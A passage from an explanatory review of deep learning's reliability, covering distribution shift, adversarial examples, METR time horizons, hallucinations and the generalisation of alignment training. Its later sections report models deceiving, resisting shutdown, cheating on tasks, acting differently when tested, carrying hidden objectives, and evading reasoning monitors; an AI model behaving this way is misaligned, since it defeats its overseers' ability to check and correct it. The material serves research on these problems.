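The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's ImageNet score barely predicted its score on the distorted images. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a system that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten copies performed similarly on photographs from the camera types used in training, but varied more on photographs from a new type.

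Using signs of the hospital raised the pneumonia detector's test score, so training any network on the same X-rays would have favored using them. Underspecification differs because the good and bad models have equal test scores, and the developer gets one or the other by chance. This makes it easier to fix in one respect, since a developer can train several copies, test them under the conditions that matter, and keep the best one without losing accuracy on the ordinary test.

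### Do more accurate models cope better?

Models that score higher on ordinary test data usually score higher on shifted data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to transformers, and compared their accuracy on both kinds of data. For ImageNet and the rebuilt test set, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models, after a standard transformation of the percentages. The fit was almost as close for satellite images from later years, and looser for wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data changed both accuracies but rarely moved the model off the line.

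This is compatible with what D'Amour and colleagues found. The line describes models whose ordinary accuracy differs by tens of points. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so the line predicts almost no difference between them, and the differences they did show are scatter around the line.

The trend does not hold in some important cases. Miller and colleagues tested tumour-detection models on tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on these images. Altering the training images more heavily reduced this variation but did not eliminate it.

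*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the trend can reverse when some of the training labels are wrong. To fit the wrong labels exactly, a network has to use irrelevant details. Relying on those details does little harm while they stay as they were in the training data, but it causes errors once they change.

An average can also hide groups of images on which the usual trend reverses. In 2025 Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues searched shifted data sets for such groups and found large ones, in some cases more than half of the data, on which the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Because they were looking for these groups, we can't tell from their result how often a user would run into one, but it is a good reason not to rely on one overall score.

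The line also provides a baseline for judging methods meant to make models more robust. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. By Recht and colleagues' formula, a model that gets 76.2% on ImageNet should get about 64.4% on the rebuilt test. A 101-layer ResNet with that ImageNet accuracy got 64.3%, so its effective robustness was about zero. CLIP, with the same ImageNet accuracy, got 70.1%, nearly six points above the line.

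CLIP's lead was much larger on more unusual images. It scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, compared with 32.6% for the ResNet, and 60.2% on sketches, compared with 25.2%. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that without any training on ImageNet's labels, CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data by up to 75%. Fitting a classifier to those labels raised ImageNet accuracy by about nine points but slightly lowered average accuracy on shifted data.

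Most of the advantage seems to come from CLIP's training images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the number of images, the use of captions and the contrastive loss as main causes. Replacing ImageNet photographs with a more varied collection made the networks substantially more robust. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found that, among models other groups had trained, those trained on broad web collections were robust and those trained on ImageNet photographs with captions were not. However, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question.

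If the images are responsible, they may have made more inputs familiar to CLIP without making it better at handling unfamiliar ones. In 2024 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings and other artwork from a web collection and trained CLIP models on the remaining photographs. These models were much worse at recognising objects in drawings. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models, except to naturally occurring shifts. Broad training data is still an improvement for users, who care whether a model works and not whether an input is new, but it helps less with conditions that are rare on the web.

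Newer models have narrowed the gap further. DINOv3 and Meta's Perception Encoder score about nine points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while the best network that Barbu and colleagues tested in 2019 scored more than 40 points lower.

Models that answer questions about images still take shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested them with questions in which something that usually accompanies the right answer points to a wrong one, and the best model got 37.9% right. The questions were based on mistakes that GPT-4o had made, so the score is a poor estimate of how often such mistakes happen in normal use, but it suggests that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

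*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes tests that change an image so that the right answer changes too, such as by swapping two objects' colours or editing a number in a chart. Models often give the same answer as before, much as DeepEyes still identified a smartphone after Lin and colleagues had replaced it with a remote control. Models that do well on everyday photographs may also do much worse on medical images or unusual viewpoints. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) cites several recent tests, including one of current models under many kinds of visual distortion, as evidence that such models can still be fragile.

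### Changes too small to see

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network give a chosen wrong answer. The changes were almost invisible to people, yet AlexNet labelled an altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with other designs or networks trained on different photographs.

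These adversarial examples are a problem for the review's account, in which layers of features respond to the details that matter and ignore the rest. A network may ignore a change in lighting that greatly alters every pixel, yet change its answer because of an alteration that no person would notice.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation in 2014. Consider a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker adds 0.01 to every input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from every input with a negative weight. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so together they raise it by 1. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by only 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. The deliberate change is 100 times as effective as random noise of the same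 size, which is why networks that cope well with noise can still fail when attacked. This advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so for a 224-by-224 colour image, which has 150,528 inputs, it would be about 388.

A deep network of ReLUs consists of linear pieces, so small changes to its input can add up much as they do in a linear model. An attacker can use backpropagation to compute how the error depends on the pixels instead of the weights, then adjust each pixel in the direction that increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues needed only one such step to make a network classify a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

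### Learning from features people can't see

The linear explanation accounts for the size of the effect but not for why networks give weight to such faint patterns. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT proposed that the patterns are useful. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

1. They took a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and altered it slightly until a trained network classified it as something else, such as a cat.
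2. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although it still looked like a dog to people.
3. They did the same for the whole training set, choosing the new category at random each time.
4. They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with their correct labels.

To a person, the labels in the training set would look like random mistakes. The new network still classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so it must have learned mainly from the alterations.

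In a stricter version, the researchers gave all photographs of one category the same wrong label. A network that relied on what people could see in the training photographs would then get almost every test photograph wrong, but the new network got 43.7% right.

Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features, because they predict the right answer in ordinary photographs but a small change can reverse them. One altered image can fool many networks partly because networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns. Non-robust features may not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year by constructing some that fooled one network but were no use for training a new one.

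Networks learn to use hospital tokens, green hillsides and invisible patterns for the same reason. The objective function compares a network's answer with the label but does not specify how the network should reach that answer. Training therefore rewards any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not people meant the network to use it.

Better training data can make a network less likely to rely on a hospital token, because the token stops being useful when pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals. But collecting more photographs of the same kind won't stop a network from using non-robust features, because those features still predict the right answer in new, unaltered photographs. For the same reason, an ordinary test won't reveal that the network uses them.

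### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training changes the objective instead. Aleksander Madry and colleagues expressed it in 2017 as a problem with two competing goals:

minimise over w: the average over training examples of [ maximum over δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ is larger than ε.

Here w is the weights, x is an image, y is its label and L is the error. The attacker's change is δ, and ε is the most that the attacker may change any one value. For each image, the training program first searches for the change that increases the error most, usually in several small steps. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. With seven attack steps for every training step, this takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

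Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, also at MIT, explained this in 2018 with an example like this one. Suppose an animal's shape identifies it as a dog or a cat 95% of the time, and no small change can alter the shape. There are also 10,000 faint clues, which average 0.03 for dogs and −0.03 for cats, each with random variation of about 1. A classifier that gives every clue a weight of 0.01 gets an average score of 3 for dogs and −3 for cats, again with random variation of about 1, so it is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who changes every clue by 0.06 can move the score by 6, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the shape is right 95% of the time with or without an attacker. Adversarial training favours the second classifier, which in this example lowers accuracy on unaltered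 images by almost five points.

Robustness is hard to measure because a defence can seem to work when it has only been tested against weak attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven worked by making the gradient hard to use. They broke six of these completely and one partly. RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, therefore tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks.

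*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 models on RobustBench with models trained in the ordinary way. The table shows the most robust model for each data set. A limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Data set | Limit on the attack | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
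| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

More than ten years after Szegedy and colleagues' discovery, attacks within these limits still defeat the best defence on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and more than a third of ImageNet images. Adversarial training still helps a great deal, since an undefended network usually gets almost none right under the same attacks, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The last column overstates this loss, because the most accurate models also have different designs and often more training data. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, those with adversarial training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on ordinary images. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress may have slowed, or researchers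 may have moved on to other problems.

These scores apply only to attackers who make a tiny change to every pixel, but a real attacker has other options. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The stickers were easy to see but looked like ordinary vandalism, and a road-sign classifier misread the sign in 84.8% of the frames.

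## How reliable are today's general-purpose models?

A model is capable of a task if it can succeed at all, and reliable if it succeeds nearly every time and people can tell in advance when it will fail. In November 2026, the best public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. They succeeded 99% of the time only on much shorter tasks, by most estimates those that take less than half an hour, though nobody has measured this limit well.

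### What a time horizon measures

The 27-hour figure is a time horizon, a measure introduced in March 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an agent is expected to complete with a given probability. An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.

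METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, was very close to this, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%.

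A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. The horizon therefore does not mean that a model can replace 27 hours of an experienced employee's work. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

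The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks. METR had needed one since at least May, when it warned that its older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in March, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowered the estimate to about 7 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time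 changed by at most 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can also add different amounts of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

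### From half the time to nearly every time

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. To estimate horizons at higher success rates, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work then has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this assumption, the horizon for a success rate p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). The multiplier is 0.322 for 80% and 0.0145 for 99%, so a 50% horizon of 27 hours becomes 8.7 hours at 80% and about 23 minutes at 99%.

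Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, better for some models and worse for others, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. It did not fit people, whose success rate fell more slowly on long tasks. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would therefore predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

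In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption that the failure rate is constant, crediting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. The curve has an extra number, k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if the rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k clearly below 1, typically about 0.6. The new multipliers are the old ones raised to the power 1/k. The table applies three curves to a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

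| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| METR's curve with β = 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |
| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds |

The existing data aren't enough to determine which curve is right at very high success rates, and Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

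The constant-rate figure for 80% is probably too high as well. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's curve gave a horizon of 12 hours at 50% but only a little over an hour at 80%, far less than the third that a constant rate would give. In a note on its methods, METR (2026) traced part of this gap to failures on tasks that should have been very easy. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few such failures flatten all of it. When METR changed the model's record to a perfect score on tasks under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better. If the newest models have a similar ratio, a 27-hour horizon at 50% implies roughly 2.5 to 7 hours at 80%, depending on which of the two curves is used.

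### Do agents repeat their successes?

An agent's 50% success rate can reflect a mix of tasks it always completes, tasks it never completes, and tasks it completes only on some runs. METR ran GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, six runs of the same task would have agreed only about 3% of the time.

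Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the third of tasks with mixed results. Its success rate on a single attempt is then 50% across all tasks. If it makes seven attempts at each task and a checker picks out any correct one, it solves 66% of the tasks, a measure of capability. If all seven attempts have to be right, it solves 34%, a measure of reliability. More attempts would barely change either figure, because GPT-5 always solves one third of the tasks and always fails another third.

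Differences between tasks could also explain why the failure rate seems to fall as a task goes on, a possibility Ord had raised in 2025. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of failing per hour on half of its tasks and a 1% chance on the other half. The average starts at 10.5%. After ten hours, about nine in ten of the attempts that haven't failed are on the safer tasks, and the average has dropped to 3%, although the rate never changed on any single task. A constant rate may therefore still hold within each task.

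Some benchmarks now directly test whether a model can repeat its success on the same task. In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra published τ-bench, in which agents handle customer requests under a shop's or an airline's rules. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. Independent attempts would have given a far lower figure, 2%, so here, too, many of the failures were concentrated in particular tasks.

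In February 2026 Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 14 models on τ-bench and a set of research questions. They scored consistency between runs, tolerance of reworded instructions and faulty tools, the accuracy of the models' stated confidence, and the harm done by mistakes. Newer models were considerably more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable overall. This matters because a business can work around predictable failures. A shop whose agent always mishandles exchanges can send exchanges to a person, but it can't do that if the agent mishandles one request in twenty at random.

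### Results on real work

The length of a task is also a poor guide to whether a model can do it outside a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents used by the company's own researchers completed an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the second group complex inference coding.

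METR's curve would predict that a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on roughly 80% to 90% of three-hour tasks, so 46% is low. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that extrapolations from benchmarks overstate the 80% horizon for real work by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Naam lists an important objection, that some of the tasks people give agents may be impossible. If a tenth of them are, a model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. That could explain some of the difference, but hardly a factor of 33.

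Scoring probably explains more. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was usable without further work, because it lacked things like documentation and proper tests. Models also do worse on tasks that a program can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in its November update METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

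*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

This unevenness is what one would expect, since developers can apply far more reinforcement learning where a program supplies the score.

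### Why models state falsehoods

In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offered two explanations for why language models make confident false statements. To illustrate the problem, they asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

The first explanation concerns rare facts. Spelling follows patterns that a network can learn, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. Kalai and colleagues proved that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has learned to imitate that text will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.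 Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in a text helps estimate how many are missing from it. The result doesn't apply to a model that can say "I don't know", but the training text seldom contains those words where a model would need them.

The second explanation is that most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns, on average, 0.1 points more than admitting ignorance. OpenAI published an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

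| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest subtracting points for mistakes and stating the penalty in the question. If the penalty is nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

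This remedy works only if a model can estimate how likely its answers are to be right. There is some evidence that it can, at least before fine-tuning. OpenAI reported in 2023 that, after pre-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers on a multiple-choice test closely matched how often those answers were right. The match was less close after the training that made the model a helpful assistant.

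Error rates depend heavily on the questions. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis asked models 6,000 difficult questions without letting them search the web. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53%. When it did not produce the correct answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining, so it answered about 41% of the questions incorrectly. On a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found at least one major factual error in 4.8% of GPT-5's answers when the model reasoned first, compared with 22% for o3, released four months earlier. These rates are closer to what users experience. At GPT-5's rate, someone who asked twenty questions had about a 63% chance of receiving at least one answer with a major error, if errors were spread evenly.

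### Does good conduct generalise?

Developers also train models to behave well, for instance to be honest and not to sabotage a task. They can't list the right action for every situation, so they train on examples and rely on the model to generalise. More than one rule can fit the examples, as with the detector that recognised hospitals instead of pneumonia. A model trained to be honest might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training examples.

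In May 2026 Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of training in "Teaching Claude Why", using older Claude models. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave to achieve a goal. Training directly on similar cases improved its score on this test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training on conversations in which the model advised people about their ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the model faced no dilemma itself in those conversations. Stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

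A higher score is therefore weak evidence of better conduct if the model was trained on cases like the test, and much stronger evidence if it was trained on something quite different. The experiment also suggests that developers could train models on examples that explain the reasons for good conduct, since fewer wrong rules seem to fit such examples. But a test of fictional dilemmas covers only a small part of what a model might do.

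Narrow training can also have broad effects that nobody intended or predicted. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. This did not happen when the requests in the training examples said that the same code was for a computer security class, so the model apparently generalized from something like the intention behind the code.

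Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His assessment is frank, given that Anthropic has good reason to want the training to work. Kutasov and colleagues' results don't contradict it. They found methods that generalised better than the obvious one on older models, but they didn't show that today's training generalises well.

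Reliability is harder to measure when models recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking rules. The rate of such actions across a wide range of test scenarios fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that recognising a test itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

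### Checking a system whose features nobody wrote

Engineers who write the control program for a lift can check each part against a specification of what it must do. Developers of a neural network specify the data, the architecture and the objective, but training produces the features, and there is no specification to check them against. Anthropic's constitution specifies how Claude should behave, but not which features should produce that behaviour. Confidence in such a system has to come from testing it, monitoring it, examining its internals and checking its outputs.

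Testing can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing 3,000 random tests in a row, so 3,000 straight passes give about 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000. The same confidence in a rate below one in a million takes about three million straight passes, which is practical for short questions but not for tasks that run for hours. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which is false if the inputs change or the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

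Monitoring avoids this problem because it covers real use. A second model can read what an agent writes while it works and flag anything suspicious. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. But when failures are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, it will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one real one, and a person has to check them all.

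A monitor that reads reasoning also misses whatever a model works out without writing it down. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, without written reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes, and that this length has doubled roughly every year since 2019. For now, a model would still have to write out a plan that takes hours to work out, although it could do so misleadingly. A brief decision to slant an answer might not appear in the written reasoning at all.

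Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, can reveal causes of a model's behavior that do not appear in its answers or written reasoning. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective, getting high scores from the flawed network that rated its answers, and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internals and training data, and one of them found the objective with the help of a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find.

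Showing that a model has no hidden objective is much harder, because current methods recover only some of the model's features. When OpenAI replaced part of GPT-4's internal representation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction in 2024, the model's predictions became only as accurate as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. The part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct could contain an important feature.

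People can check a model's outputs without understanding the network. When a proof checker or good program tests can catch its errors, an unreliable model needs more attempts but does little harm. But METR's results on open-source code show how much an automatic check can miss. Agents sometimes exploit these gaps, so METR has people review suspicious runs for cheating before it publishes a time horizon. Checking legal advice or a research plan usually requires a person's judgement, which is slow and fallible.

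Outside evaluators can repeat a developer's tests and look for mistakes the developer missed, but their findings depend on their access. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers and probably could not fully automate AI research. METR based these conclusions on access through Anthropic's programming interface and information the company supplied, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

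METR had much closer access for a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely present its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to describe which conclusions relied on the missing evidence, so readers know where they have to trust METR's judgement.

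## Where do the three authors stand now?

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. They now disagree about whether language models are the right path to more capable AI, and about whether AI could wipe out humanity.

### What they conceded together in 2021

The lecture that came with the prize was their follow-up to the review. In it, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, wrote that larger networks trained on more data would keep improving, but that deep learning had deficiencies that "cannot be overcome by scaling alone". They listed three:

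- Supervised learning needs too many labelled examples, and reinforcement learning needs too many trials.
- Networks cope with distribution shift less well than people do, so their performance tends to drop between the laboratory and the field.
- Deep learning works best on tasks that people do quickly and without effort, such as recognising an object. Its use for tasks that take a deliberate sequence of steps was "still in its infancy".

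The 2015 review had barely mentioned the need for data or the effects of distribution shift. The lecture also credited Fei-Fei Li's data set for the 2012 ImageNet result, which the review had not done.

They proposed several remedies. Networks could learn more from observation, because a video contains vastly more information than a label. Groups of units could represent whole objects, with their positions and parts, which the three researchers expected to make networks far less vulnerable to adversarial examples. "Fast weights", which change quickly and then fade, could serve as a short-term memory. For reasoning, they wanted networks that discover causes and recombine familiar pieces of knowledge, still using vectors instead of symbols.

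Learning from observation is now standard, and the recurrent layers in models such as Kimi K3 are a form of fast weights. Networks built around whole objects have not been widely adopted. Reasoning improved mainly through written steps and reinforcement learning, which the lecture had left outside its scope. The claim about scaling was about half right, because reasoning did need a new kind of training, but that training worked on existing transformers.

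### LeCun: predict the representation, not the pixels

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reported from a July conference that LeCun considers large language models a dead end.

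LeCun explains his reasons most clearly in an interview with a Google executive in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He says he had spent at least ten years working on video prediction and did not expect self-supervised learning to succeed mainly with text. He also says that many researchers suspected recurrent networks "would not go very far", although the 2015 review expected a great deal from them. He makes three objections to language models. Their method of predicting every detail doesn't suit noisy data from cameras and other sensors. They don't predict how an action will change the world, so they can't plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal. And experts can never write enough examples to cover all the unusual questions people ask.

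His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree whose leaves fill 1,000 pixels, and each leaf pixel is randomly black or white in every frame. A network that predicts pixels can do no better than guess grey (0.5) for each leaf pixel, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel and 250 in total. That may be far larger than any error about the ball. A language model handles uncertainty by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but the leaves alone have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns.

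A JEPA has an encoder, which turns each frame into a vector, and a predictor, which predicts the next frame's vector. The encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the ball's position. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, trained one with the following loss, in the notation of *JEPA-x* (2026) slightly simplified:

loss = ‖g(Z, a) − z‖² + β·Ω

Here z is the vector for the next frame, Z the vectors for recent frames, a the action taken, and g the predictor. Without the last term, the encoder could make the predictor always right by giving every frame the same vector, a failure called collapse. Ω is a penalty that is small only when the vectors are spread out in a bell curve in every direction, and β sets its weight.

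To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, tries many sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks the one that should end closest to the goal. The LeWorldModel network has 15 million weights and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than systems built on large pre-trained models, and its results on simple control tasks were competitive. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct, made its representations useful for choosing actions.

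These results support JEPA as an efficient design, but they come from small tasks. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May found that current models of this kind are still brittle. The argument from the number of possible frames is also weaker than it seems, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens, and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. LeCun's stronger argument is that predicting details such as the leaves on a tree wastes effort. Even so, the Minecraft system Dreamer 4 learned its representation by reconstructing video frames.

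The best reply to LeCun's objection about planning comes from mathematics. He calls having a language model write many answers and something else rate them a "very primitive" form of search. But with a proof checker rating their answers, models that write out their reasoning have settled problems that people had worked on for decades.

### Bengio: a predictor with nothing to gain

Bengio changed his research direction in 2023 because companies were progressing so fast, and later founded the nonprofit LawZero. He worries about agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve goals. Language models learn to imitate people, who want to survive and get their way, and developers then reward the models for answers that people like. He thinks both steps can give a model goals that nobody specified. His evidence includes tests in which models deceived people, resisted shutdown or changed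 their behaviour when they detected an evaluation.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) described its central part, a predictor that would take a statement and some context and return the probability that the statement is true. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the degree of belief that the evidence justifies given a set of prior beliefs.

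Most text would appear in the training data as "someone claimed X", not as "X". Suppose a drug has a 50% prior probability of working. If the manufacturer would say it works 95% of the time when it does and 90% of the time when it doesn't, the manufacturer's claim raises the probability only to 51%. If an independent trial would report a benefit 80% of the time when the drug works and 5% of the time when it doesn't, a positive report raises the probability to 94%. A model that imitates text learns what people tend to write about the drug, not whether it works.

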